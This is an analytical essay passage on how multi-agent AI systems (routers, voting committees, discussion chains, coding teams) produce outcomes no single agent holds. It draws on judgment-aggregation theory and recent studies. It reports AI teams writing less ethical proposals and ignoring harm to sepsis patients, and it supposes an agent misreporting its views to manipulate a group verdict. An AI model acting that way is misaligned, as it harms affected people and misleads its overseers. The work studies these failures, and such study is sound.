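A fallback need not be weaker than the model it replaces. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 5, which now answers flagged biology requests, a score of 63 and Fable 5 a score of 62. The company's newer leaderboard entries also show when a score belongs to more than one model. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* includes "Default Fallback" in the name of each Fable 5.1 entry.

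### From single answers to patterns

Even if every answer has one author, a pattern across the answers may be absent from each author's own behavior. For a router that uses only the input, the system's probability of giving answer y to input x is

P_S(y|x) = Σᵢ ρᵢ(x) Pᵢ(y|x)

The router sends x to agent i with probability ρᵢ(x), and agent i then answers y with probability Pᵢ(y|x). Suppose the router sends a file to agent A with probability 0.3 and to agent B with probability 0.7. If A refuses it with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.9, the system refuses with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69.

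The formula also covers a fallback that happens before the original model has written anything. It doesn't cover a fallback that happens when a classifier interrupts Fable halfway through a reply, because the choice of model may then depend on what Fable has written as well as on x.

For any one input, the system's probability of giving a particular answer is a weighted average of the agents' probabilities, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. A router can't make a refusal more likely than the strictest agent would, whereas a selector that picks from 16 drafts can make a rare warning many times more common. Over many inputs, however, the system's average error rate can fall outside the range of the agents' rates. Suppose half of the files concern pensions and half concern housing. Agent A gets every pension file wrong and every housing file right, and agent B does the reverse,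 so each alone is wrong half the time. If the router sends pension files to A and housing files to B, the system is always wrong. If it does the opposite, the system is always right.

Testing each model separately may show little about a product that routes between them. In one test, OpenAI used prompts designed to trick GPT-5's models into helping with non-violent crime. The fast model produced unsafe output in 6.6% of cases and the reasoning model in 0.5%. If the router had sent half of the prompts to each model at random, the rate would have been about 3.6%. But the router chose models partly by the prompts' content, so the product's rate could have been below 0.5% or slightly above 6.6%.

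A company can also change the router without changing the models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from users on its free and Go plans to a reasoning model. Those questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default.

Such a change could treat groups of people differently. In one example, the benefit office adds two agents, D and E, to handle requests for more time to supply a missing document. D grants every request, and E refuses every one. The router sends requests in English to D and requests in Spanish to E.

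| Language of request | D alone | E alone | The system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | grants | refuses | grants |
| Spanish | grants | refuses | refuses |

All four premises hold for each letter: one agent wrote every word, that agent read the request unaltered, it would have given the same answer alone, and the router added no text. But the system treats applicants differently depending on the language they write in, although neither agent does. Translating a request from English into Spanish doesn't change either agent's answer, but it changes the system's answer from a grant to a refusal.

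E's disposition correctly explains each refusal, but together these explanations don't explain the pattern. E refuses everybody, which can't explain why people who write in English get their extensions.

Less extreme agents can produce the same kind of pattern. Suppose D grants 90% of requests and E grants 60%, in either language. If the router sends D 80% of English requests but only 30% of Spanish ones, the system grants 84% of English requests and 69% of Spanish ones. For two agents that ignore language, the gap equals the difference in routing multiplied by the difference between the agents:

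(0.8 − 0.3) × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15

The gap disappears if the router ignores language or if the two agents grant requests equally often.

ChatGPT may have produced a mild version of this pattern, with users divided by subscription instead of language. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for free users and gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, replies with a factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with an older model, and 68% less common with Sol. If those results carried over to ordinary use, and both groups asked the same number of similar questions, free users would get 38 faulty replies for every 32 that subscribers got. The product would be less reliable for people who don't pay, even if each model answered them as it would answer a subscriber.

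### Masks, mimics and extrinsic dispositions

The philosophical concepts of masks and mimics help separate the system's behavior from its agents' dispositions. Fable's classifiers can act as a mask. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also gave a small group of organizations access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. But in a test that blocked flagged requests instead of sending them to Opus, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. Fable's classifiers stop the underlying model from showing a disposition it has in both products.

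Whether Fable 5 has the disposition depends on what "Fable 5" means. If the name covers the whole product, the classifiers are part of Fable 5, and it is more natural to say that Fable 5 lacks the disposition. An engineer who wants to know what could happen if the classifiers failed needs information about the underlying model, while a user who wants to know what help to expect needs information about the product.

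In the benefit office, the router is a mimic because it makes E look biased. An auditor who read only E's letters might find hundreds of refusals, all to people who wrote in Spanish. The auditor could expose the mimic by sending E some requests in English, which E would also refuse.

A router can also hide a bias that both agents have. Suppose D instead grants 90% of English requests and 80% of Spanish ones, while E grants 80% and 70%. Each agent's grant rate is ten percentage points lower for Spanish requests. If the router sends English requests to E and Spanish requests to D, the system grants 80% in both languages. An audit of the system would show no gap, but one would appear if the office retired either agent and sent every request to the other.

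Some philosophers also accept extrinsic dispositions, which a thing has partly because of its surroundings. A key that opens a certain door loses that power if someone changes the lock, although the key stays the same. Similarly, when D and E ignore language, the router in front of E might give it an extrinsic disposition to send refusals only to people who write in Spanish. An identical copy of E behind a router that ignored language would send refusals to people who wrote in either language.

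By contrast, the system's disposition to treat the languages differently depends only on its own parts, which are the router, D and E. It also extends to requests that nobody has sent. The system would refuse a new request in Spanish but grant its English translation. This is a disposition in the ordinary sense, and neither D nor E has it on its own.

But anyone who knew the router's rule and the two agents' tendencies could work out this disposition. The example therefore shows that the disposition can't be reduced to one agent, but it may still be reducible to all the agents together with the procedure.

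### Is the pattern the router's own disposition?

A defender of reduction could reply that one component, the router, does have the pattern, because it reacts to language and the agents don't. This is partly right, since an explanation of why people who write in Spanish get refusals has to mention the router, and an investigator who looked only for a biased agent would miss the router's role.

But the router is disposed only to send English requests to one agent and Spanish requests to another, and doesn't grant or refuse anything itself. If the office swapped D and E and left the router unchanged, people who wrote in English would get the refusals. If the office replaced E with a second copy of D, everyone would get an extension. The router would behave the same way in all these cases, so its disposition alone can't explain whether either group gets refusals, or which group does.

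The reply is stronger for a router that responds to results. Suppose the office can grant only half of the requests and keeps training its router to reduce complaints. If people who write in Spanish complain less often after a refusal, the router learns to send them to the agent that refuses. If D and E were swapped, further training would reverse the routing and restore the pattern. We could then fairly say that the router, together with its training, tends towards that result. OpenAI trained GPT-5's router on signals that included users' preferences and measured correctness, so its choices could also change in response to the models behind it.

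The gap in refusals between the two languages requires both a difference in routing and a difference between the agents, so an engineer could remove it by changing either. If the router assigned each request to D or E with equal probability, applicants in both languages would be refused half the time, because E would still refuse everyone it received. If the office replaced E with another copy of D, everyone would get an extension. But the router would still separate applicants by language, so the gap could return if the office later changed one of the agents.

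## Linked questions and judgments that no agent holds

In the routing examples, each letter expressed the view of the agent that wrote it, and only the pattern across letters reflected no agent's view. When a system answers several linked questions, even a single answer can contradict every agent it consulted. Here the questions are linked because the law makes an applicant eligible (r) exactly when they meet both the residence requirement (p) and the income requirement (q). Suppose the office must give reasons for its decision, so it takes a majority vote on each of the three questions.

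| | Resident (p) | Income below the limit (q) | Eligible (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every agent's answers are consistent with the law, but the majority's answers are not. The office would have to tell the applicant that she is resident, that her income is below the limit, and that she is not eligible.

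In the 1980s, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. A majority may find that a contract was valid, and a majority may find that the defendant breached it, while a majority finds that he is not liable. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem can affect any group that reasons about linked questions. Philosophers call this general form the discursive dilemma. Grandi (2018) points to earlier versions from 1922 and 1952 in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*.

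The contradiction arises because different pairs of agents form the majorities. A and B accept p, A and C accept q, and only A accepts both. If the same two agents had accepted p and q, they would also have accepted r, and the majority's answers would have been consistent.

Grandi proves that majority voting never breaks the rules linking the questions when those rules can be broken down into conditions that each involve at most two answers. With an odd number of agents, any two majorities share at least one member. If the majority's answers broke a condition on two answers, that shared member's answers would break it too. The benefit law contains two such conditions, that anyone eligible is resident and that anyone eligible has an income below the limit. But it also requires that any resident with an income below the limit is eligible. This condition involves three answers, and three majorities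 need not share a member.

### Deriving some answers from others

A system can avoid the contradiction by voting on some questions and deriving the rest. The premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on p and on q and then applies the law, which gives "yes" on r even though two of the three agents reject r. The office could also vote on r first and derive one of the premises, or use a stricter voting rule for all three questions.

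| Procedure | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on p and q, derive r | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote on r and p, derive q | yes | no | no |
| Vote on r and q, derive p | no | yes | no |
| Answer "yes" only where every agent does, otherwise "no" | no | no | no |

All four results are consistent with the law. Voting on p and q gives exactly A's answers, but the output cannot be attributed to A alone. If B had answered "no" on residence, a majority would have rejected p and the office would have refused the claim, even with A's answers unchanged. B's "yes" on residence therefore helps grant a claim that B would refuse. The strictest rule gives a set of answers that no agent holds.

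Systems that keep records may derive answers over a long period. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions limit which answers are consistent. Similarly, if the office's system has already recorded that the applicant is resident and has a low income, it cannot follow the majority on r without revising the record. With the same table, the order in which the questions came up can determine the outcome of the claim.

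With more than two conditions, the premise-based procedure can reach a conclusion that everyone rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so the premise-based procedure approves the sacrifice.

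Neither voting on the premises nor voting on the conclusion is always more accurate. Suppose each of the three agents is right about p 80% of the time and right about q 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. For an applicant who meets both conditions, the premise-based procedure reaches the correct decision about 80% of the time and a majority vote on r does so about 70% of the time. For an applicant who meets only one condition, the figures are 91% and 93%. When the two procedures disagree, the premise-based one always grants the claim. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how the office weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful grants.

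The law specifies which questions the office must treat as premises. List and Pettit point out that in other cases people may disagree about this. Someone who is more confident that a conclusion is false than that each premise is true can reasonably reject a premise instead of accepting the conclusion.

### Specialists who overrule a unanimous group

Suppose the office sends the residence question to B and the income question to C, and a short program derives eligibility from their answers. B answers "yes" on p and C answers "yes" on q, so the system declares the applicant eligible. But B would refuse her because of her income, and C because of her residence.

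The finding that she is resident belongs to B in the sense set out for routed answers, since B wrote it and would have given the same finding working alone. The finding about her income belongs to C in the same sense. The decision that she is eligible belongs to neither. A agrees with the decision, but the system never consults A. If the office removes A, the decision contradicts the view of every remaining agent.

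*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) describes the same conflict in a committee of climate experts. Half the members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed some threshold, and the other half on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half accepts the claim it is expert on and rejects the other claim, and everyone rejects the conclusion that there will be global warming. If each half decides the claim it is expert on, the committee accepts both claims, which together imply the conclusion that all its members reject.

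The paradox takes its name from a 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. In Dietrich and List's version of his example, Lewd wants to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and Prude does not. Both also want Prude to read it if Lewd does. If each decides for himself whether to read the book, Lewd reads it and Prude does not, contrary to the wish they share.

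Their theorem concerns three conditions on the rule that combines the judgments:

1. Universal domain: the rule accepts every combination of individual judgments, as long as each individual's judgments are consistent and complete.
2. Minimal rights: at least two individuals each have at least one question on which the group's answer is always their own.
3. Unanimity: the group accepts whatever all its members accept.

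A rule can meet all three conditions and always give consistent results if and only if the questions are not connected. Questions are connected when every pair of them is linked. Two questions are linked if there is an answer to each, and a set of further answers, such that the further answers are consistent with either answer alone but not with both together.

The office's questions are connected. p and q are linked because "not eligible" is consistent with either "resident" or "income below the limit", but not with both together. "Not resident" on its own contradicts "eligible", and so does "income above the limit".

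The proof follows the same pattern as the example. B has the right to decide p, and C has the right to decide q. By universal domain, the rule must handle a case in which B accepts p, C accepts q, and B, C and any other agents all reject r. The group must then accept p because of B's right and q because of C's, and must reject r because everyone does. These answers are inconsistent. The system cannot avoid the inconsistency by leaving r open, because unanimity requires it to answer "no".

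Replacing each specialist with a panel doesn't remove the conflict. Dietrich and List prove the same result for separate subgroups, even if a subgroup's judgment prevails only when all its members agree. The conflict also persists when agents report probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

There are exceptions when an agent defers to other agents on their topics or has no view on those topics. If C deferred to B about residence, it would accept both p and q and therefore r, so the two agents would no longer be unanimous. Dietrich and List show that it is enough for one member to defer to all the others on their topics. If C instead accepts q and has no view on p, it can't consistently reject r, because that would commit it to rejecting p.

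Many software pipelines seem to fit this last description, since an agent that checks payslips may never receive a question about residence. But C may have been silent only because nobody asked it. If C would answer "no" on eligibility when asked, it is still disposed to refuse the claim, which conflicts with the system's decision even if the conflict does not appear in the logs. An engineer could find it by sending each specialist the whole file and asking for a verdict.

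It can be right to overrule a unanimous group. For expert judgments, Dietrich and List treat this as a question of which rule is more likely to find the truth. Suppose B is right about residence 95% of the time but right about income only 60% of the time, and the reverse is true of C. Suppose the four possible combinations of p and q are equally common and all errors are independent. When B and C answer as they do in the table, the applicant is eligible about 86% of the time, so the derived "yes" is much more reliable than the unanimous "no", which rests on each agent's weaker judgment.

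If B and C were each right 80% of the time on both questions instead, their opposite answers would cancel out. The chance that the applicant was eligible would remain at 25%, so the unanimous "no" would be right 75% of the time. An office that lets its specialists overrule the group therefore needs evidence that each specialist is more accurate on its own topic than the other agents are.

### Dependence on whole sets of judgments

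These procedures refute the claim that the system's answer on r depends only on the agents' answers and confidence on r. To see this, change one cell of the table, so that B answers "no" on residence. The three agents' answers to p, q and r are now:

- A: yes, yes, yes
- B: no, no, no
- C: no, yes, no

Each agent is still consistent and gives the same answer on r as before. Suppose their confidence in those answers also stays the same. The majority now rejects p, so the premise-based procedure's answer on r changes from "yes" to "no". The procedure that sends p to B and q to C also changes from "yes" to "no". Someone who knew only the agents' views on eligibility could not have predicted either change.

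The output on r therefore depends on the agents' judgments across the whole set of linked questions, as *Group Agency and Supervenience* argues a rational group's judgments generally must. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* adds that the results of a premise-based procedure may be attitudes that the group could endorse if it acted as an agent in its own right, rather than summaries of its members' attitudes.

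Some rules do stay consistent while treating each question separately. One is to adopt A's answer to every question. Another, for the office's three questions, is to answer "yes" only where every agent does. All the agents accept r exactly when all of them accept both p and q, so the results always agree with the law. But this rule lets any one agent block a "yes" on any question. In the original table, the office would find that the applicant is not resident and that her income is too high, although a majority of the agents rejects each finding.

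Whether such rules exist depends on how the questions are linked. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2011) worked out which sets of propositions a group can decide one by one while treating its members equally or giving none of them a veto. With sufficiently strong links, the only rule that decides each question solely from the agents' answers to it, respects unanimity and stays consistent is to copy one agent's answers to every question.

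Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, prove a similar result for judgments about what must or may be true. Their theorem covers only special sets of statements built from a single proposition, so it doesn't rule out letting the office's agents answer "possibly eligible". But it shows that having agents judge what must or may be true, instead of plain facts, does not automatically remove the problem.

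The premise-based procedure meets the weaker condition of setwise dependence. The output on r depends only on the table and the procedure, so the weakest claim of reduction still holds.

A reply, *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality*, doubts that a rational group needs even setwise supervenience. It suggests that systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some of its members' behavioral dispositions is probably enough to remove any mystery about group agency. In software, setwise dependence could fail in a system that keeps records. If the system accepted p last year on the advice of agents that have since been replaced, its answer on r may depend on judgments that no current agent makes. The output would then reduce to the current agents and the procedure only if the stored record counts as part of the input.

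### The impossibility theorem

The contradiction is not peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit consider groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. They look for a rule whose results are always complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete results leave no question open, and deductively closed results include everything on the list that follows from them. The rule should also meet three conditions:

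1. Universal domain: it accepts any combination of individual judgments that are themselves complete, consistent and deductively closed.
2. Anonymity: exchanging the members' judgments among themselves does not change the result.
3. Systematicity: the group's answer on each proposition depends only on the members' answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They prove that no such rule exists. The office's table proves this for three agents. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of agents who accept a statement can matter. "Resident", "income below the limit" and "not eligible" are each accepted by two agents, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent. If the group rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "eligible", which implies "resident", which it rejected.

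Every procedure for the office must therefore give up something.

| Procedure | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | Consistency |
| Always follow A | Anonymity |
| Vote on p and q, derive r | Systematicity |
| Send p to B and q to C, derive r | Anonymity and systematicity |
| Answer only where all agents agree | Completeness |

A fixed spokesman treats every question alike but uses only one agent's answers. The premise-based procedure treats the agents alike but decides r differently from p and q. The topic router violates anonymity, because exchanging B's and C's answers would change its output on r from "yes" to "no". It also violates systematicity, because if B answered "yes" and C answered "no" on both p and q, the system would accept p and reject q.

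A group that is willing to leave questions open doesn't always need full agreement. List and Pettit report that, with k yes-or-no questions, the results are consistent if the group accepts only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For the office's three questions, the threshold is more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the agents then dissent from each accepted answer, so at least one agent agrees with all of them, and that agent's judgments are consistent. With 100 agents, 67 votes would be enough. With three agents, all of them have to agree, and given the votes in the table, every question would stay open.

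Universal domain can also be relaxed. Majority voting is consistent if the agents can be ordered in a line so that, on every question, those answering "yes" are all on one side and those answering "no" are all on the other. With an odd number of agents, the majority's answers are then those of the middle agent. After B's answer on residence changes to "no", the order A, C, B has this property, and the majority's answers are C's. No such order exists for the original table, because each agent is alone in its answer to one of the questions and so would have to be at an end of the line, which is impossible for three agents.

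Agents that differ only in how strict they are always line up in this way, from the most lenient to the strictest, so a committee of them can take a majority vote on every question without contradicting itself. A committee may contradict itself if its agents are strict about different things, as when an office gives one agent detailed instructions about income and another detailed instructions about residence.

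### Numerical estimates

Many systems combine numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the problem remains. In their example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the first two multiplied together.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
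|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures multiply correctly. But multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP figure is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, while the average GDP figure is 3,016 billion. An office whose agents estimate an applicant's hourly pay, hours and total earnings could run into the same contradiction.

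Their new theorem applies whenever a constraint ties together three or more variables and doesn't break down into constraints on pairs. In such cases, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts every combination of consistent individual estimates.
- The collective estimates are always consistent.
- The rule treats all individuals equally.
- When the group is divided between two sets of estimates, the rule does not favor either set in advance.
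- The collective estimate of each variable depends only on the individual estimates of that variable.
- If an individual switches to the collective estimates, those estimates do not change.

Dietrich and List consider the last two conditions the easiest to question. A group has no obvious reason to ignore its members' estimates of employment when it estimates GDP. They suggest a premise-based repair, in which the group takes the median for output per worker and the median for the number of workers, then multiplies them. This gives Expert 3's figures, although no rule singled out Expert 3. Applying the same method to averages gives 103,000 euros, 30 million workers and 3,090 billion euros, none of which any expert proposed.

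A rule that violates either of those two conditions gives some agent an opportunity to manipulate the result, that is, to move the group's answer on a question closer to its own by misreporting its views. B has this opportunity under the premise-based procedure. If it answers truthfully, the office grants the claim, but if it reports "no" on residence, the office refuses, which is B's own view on eligibility. An agent whose instructions or training favored refusals might learn to do this. Its "no" on residence would then be poor evidence of how it reads residence documents.

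Large groups could avoid the contradiction under ideal conditions. Dietrich and List prove that, if the individuals judge independently, are equally reliable and are competent on every variable, the group's medians become almost certain to be correct as the group grows. Correct medians would be consistent because the true values are consistent. An individual is competent on a variable if they have a less than even chance of overestimating it and a less than even chance of underestimating it. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, and the shared errors that Kohli and others found in language models violate the independence assumption.

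### What a test on language models would need

Researchers have studied these problems for software agents for some time. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) recommended the field's methods to designers of multi-agent systems. She observed that people usually avoid such problems by talking until they reach a consensus, which artificial agents could not yet do. Dietrich and List also mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as an application. Neither work tests a committee of language models. The voting experiments by Li and Hai and by Kohli could not reveal contradictory majorities because they asked for only one judgment per case.

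It is therefore unclear how often the dilemma occurs in practice. If three independent agents were each right 80% of the time on each premise, the dilemma would affect about 10% of applicants who meet both conditions and about 2% of those who meet only one. Shared errors would probably make it rarer, since agents that give identical answers cannot produce it. Giving the agents different specialisms could make it more common.

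A test could use files from the office and ask each agent about p, q and r separately. It would also have to check whether each agent's own answers are consistent. List and Pettit assume that they are, but acknowledge that people's answers often aren't. Language models' answers may not be either. If A answered "yes" on both premises and "no" on eligibility, the system could contradict itself just by following A, and the cause would be A's answers rather than the way the office combines answers.

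## When agents read one another's answers

In most of the procedures described so far, the agents wrote their answers separately. In many systems, though, an agent reads messages from other agents before it answers. Its output is then aᵢ(x, m), where m stands for those messages, and this can differ from aᵢ(x), the answer it would give after reading only the file x.

Suppose the office uses only A, which tends to answer "yes" on eligibility, and B, which tends to answer "no". Whichever agent answers first gives its own view, and the other repeats that answer.

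| | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | yes | no |
| A speaks first | yes | yes |
| B speaks first | no | no |

The last two rows have the same agents, instructions and file, but opposite verdicts, each unanimous. Any rule that picks one of the final answers returns the first speaker's answer. When A speaks first, B writes a "yes" that it wouldn't have written alone, so B's answer fails one of the premises for attributing a routed answer to its author. A's leaning and B's deference together explain the unanimous "yes", and the speaking order explains why A's leaning decided the verdict rather than B's.

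Agreement reached this way is weak evidence, as is agreement between models that share errors. If two agents copy the first agent's answer, all three agree, but the verdict is no more reliable than that answer.

Order can also matter when nobody defers. If the last speaker makes the decision and both agents keep their own views, the order A–B produces "no" and the order B–A produces "yes". More generally, suppose the second speaker copies the first with probability d and otherwise gives its own view. The decision is then "yes" with probability d in the order A–B and 1 − d in the order B–A. The first speaker has the advantage if d is above one half, and the last speaker does if d is below one half. An experiment that changes the order can detect either advantage.

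### Changing the order of roles

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how the order of agents affected decisions on 5,760 invented credit applications. Four agents running on the same model took the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent read the application and everything earlier agents had written, and the last one made the binding decision.

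| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

For Llama 70B, the gap between the strictest and most lenient orders is about 1,250 applications. Approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper also gives a narrower range for the smallest model, from 67% to above 95%. The models are also fairly old, having been released in 2024.

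The model and the role instructions stayed fixed, so the comparison between orders is sound without a solo baseline. Bajaj and colleagues also attribute the differences to interaction rather than to the roles' own tendencies, a claim that requires a solo baseline. They state that the roles' approval rates were much closer together when each ran alone, but they publish no figures for this.

Another of their results seems to conflict with it. In the larger models, the agents agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error. The first agent reads only the application, so it gives the same answer in the chain as it would alone. If the later agents nearly always repeat that answer, the approval rate for each order must be close to the first role's solo rate, and the solo rates must differ between roles about as much as the approval rates differ between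 orders. In that case, once the order is fixed, the first agent almost entirely determines the verdict. With the smallest model, agreement was about 90% and later agents corrected about 20% of errors, so their own leanings had more effect.

Bajaj and colleagues also had the four agents answer separately and gave their answers to a judge. This removes the influence of speaking order, but with Llama 3B the system approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores.

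### Discussion among copies of one model

When different agents talk, a change in the group's answer may only mean that one agent's view has prevailed. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to answer the same way when alone, so a consistent shift needs another explanation. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shift in moral judgments in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They asked six models to rate how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of a model were told to work towards a consensus and discussed the case for six rounds, and each then gave a private final rating.

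The ratings rose for personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to his death to save five, but not significantly for impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch with the same result. For personal dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times higher in groups. All six models shifted, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three.

For example, in one discussion between two copies taking turns, the first six ratings were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Each time the rating rose, the copy that raised it wrote a message treating the other's arguments as reasons to be more lenient.

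The solo baseline is too weak to show that the other agents caused the shift. A solo agent wrote one argument and gave a rating, while a group member gave its final rating after six rounds of argument. The additional reasoning might have raised the ratings even if one agent had written all of it. The instruction to seek a consensus might also have raised them. A closer comparison would have a single agent write six successive reflections. The absence of a clear shift in impersonal dilemmas is some evidence against the idea that longer texts raise every rating. Still, the study better supports a claim about this discussion format than one about the presence of other agents.

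### Teams that divide the work

Many commercial systems give each agent a different part of the job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the team was a consultancy that wrote a proposal for a client, and in two it was a software team. The consultancy tasks were based on real enforcement cases. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending.

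With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. A language model graded the consultancy proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Some of that gap came from refusals, which received top marks for ethics and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters, who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing their source, also rated the single agents' work more ethical.

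The teams refused less often partly because, when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it. The agent that wrote the proposal was therefore less likely to see the objection. Continuing without the agents that refuse can make team refusals rare even if no agent becomes more willing to help. Suppose each of four agents would independently refuse half of all requests, and the work goes ahead if at least one is willing. The team would refuse only about 6% of requests, compared with 50% for a single agent.

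Shen and colleagues matched the solo agent to the team more closely than the moral-dilemma study did. They gave it a list of the consultancy's roles, asked it to simulate a discussion among them, and allowed it more iterations in the software tasks. The results therefore support the claim that these teams behave differently from a single agent, but they don't isolate the cause, because a team also splits the task, keeps its members' contexts separate and leaves some messages unread.

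The gap also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in consultancy shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also nearly disappeared in a task about treating hospital patients, but stayed at about 0.14 in a task about recommending news. The GPT models showed little or no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both conditions.

To find the cause, some of the same researchers then tested five Claude models on new versions of the two software tasks (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning AI Teams*). In the hospital task, a manager and eight coders built a program that decided which of 100 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so a program within budget could treat only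 14 patients, but 28 had sepsis.

The team's program caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, where the safety score was the share of recommended articles free of misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A developer could not have predicted Mythos Preview's result in the hospital team by testing it alone or in the news team.

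The coders in this basic team couldn't message one another. They read the manager's instructions and worked on shared files, so neither debate nor pressure to conform explains the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of it to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. Another language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which fell to 4 points after adjustment for these three behaviors. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the three behaviors explained the gap less well.

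Changing the team provides better evidence about the cause. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program helped with most models. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification from the manager. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help.

The solo baseline in this study is good for judging these remedies, because one version of the single agent also received a reminder that it was responsible for safety, but it is less good for separating the effect of a team from the effect of a narrow assignment. An agent's instructions are part of the agent, so a coder who builds one module is a different agent from one who builds the whole program. A closer comparison would give a single coder the same module to write, with the rest of the program already finished. If that coder also ignored the danger, the manager's division of the work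 would explain the gap between the team and the single agent without any exchange among the coders.

### Discussion as routing by influence

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, measured how much each agent's initial view affects the outcome of a discussion. They used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people influence one another's opinions. Agent i starts with a belief sᵢ, the probability it gives to each possible answer before it reads anything. After each round, its belief becomes

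bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Here γᵢ is the agent's stubbornness, the pull of its initial belief. The number αᵢ determines how much of the rest comes from its own belief in the previous round, and the weights wᵢⱼ divide what remains among the other agents. Under mild conditions the beliefs settle down, and their average is then

Σⱼ πⱼsⱼ

where πⱼ is agent j's influence and the influences add up to 1.

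Suppose A initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.1, α is zero, and A's stubbornness is 0.2 and B's is 0.6. A's belief settles at about 0.25 and B's at 0.16, for an average of 0.20. B has 79% of the influence and A has 21%. If their stubbornness values were swapped, the average would be about 0.50.

This has the same form as the formula for a router, but in a discussion the weights come from how the agents respond to one another rather than from a separate component. The agents' own dispositions are therefore part of the selection procedure.

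Bause and colleagues had five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The equation fitted the discussions closely, and the agents' influences changed from question to question. The agents usually reached a consensus, with one or a few of them having most of the influence. An agent's confidence relative to the others was an especially good predictor of its influence. A statistical model based on the agents' initial beliefs and competence identified the most influential agent about 90% of the time. In the benefit office, B might therefore have the most influence because of its confidence of 0.9, even if it had misread the payslips.

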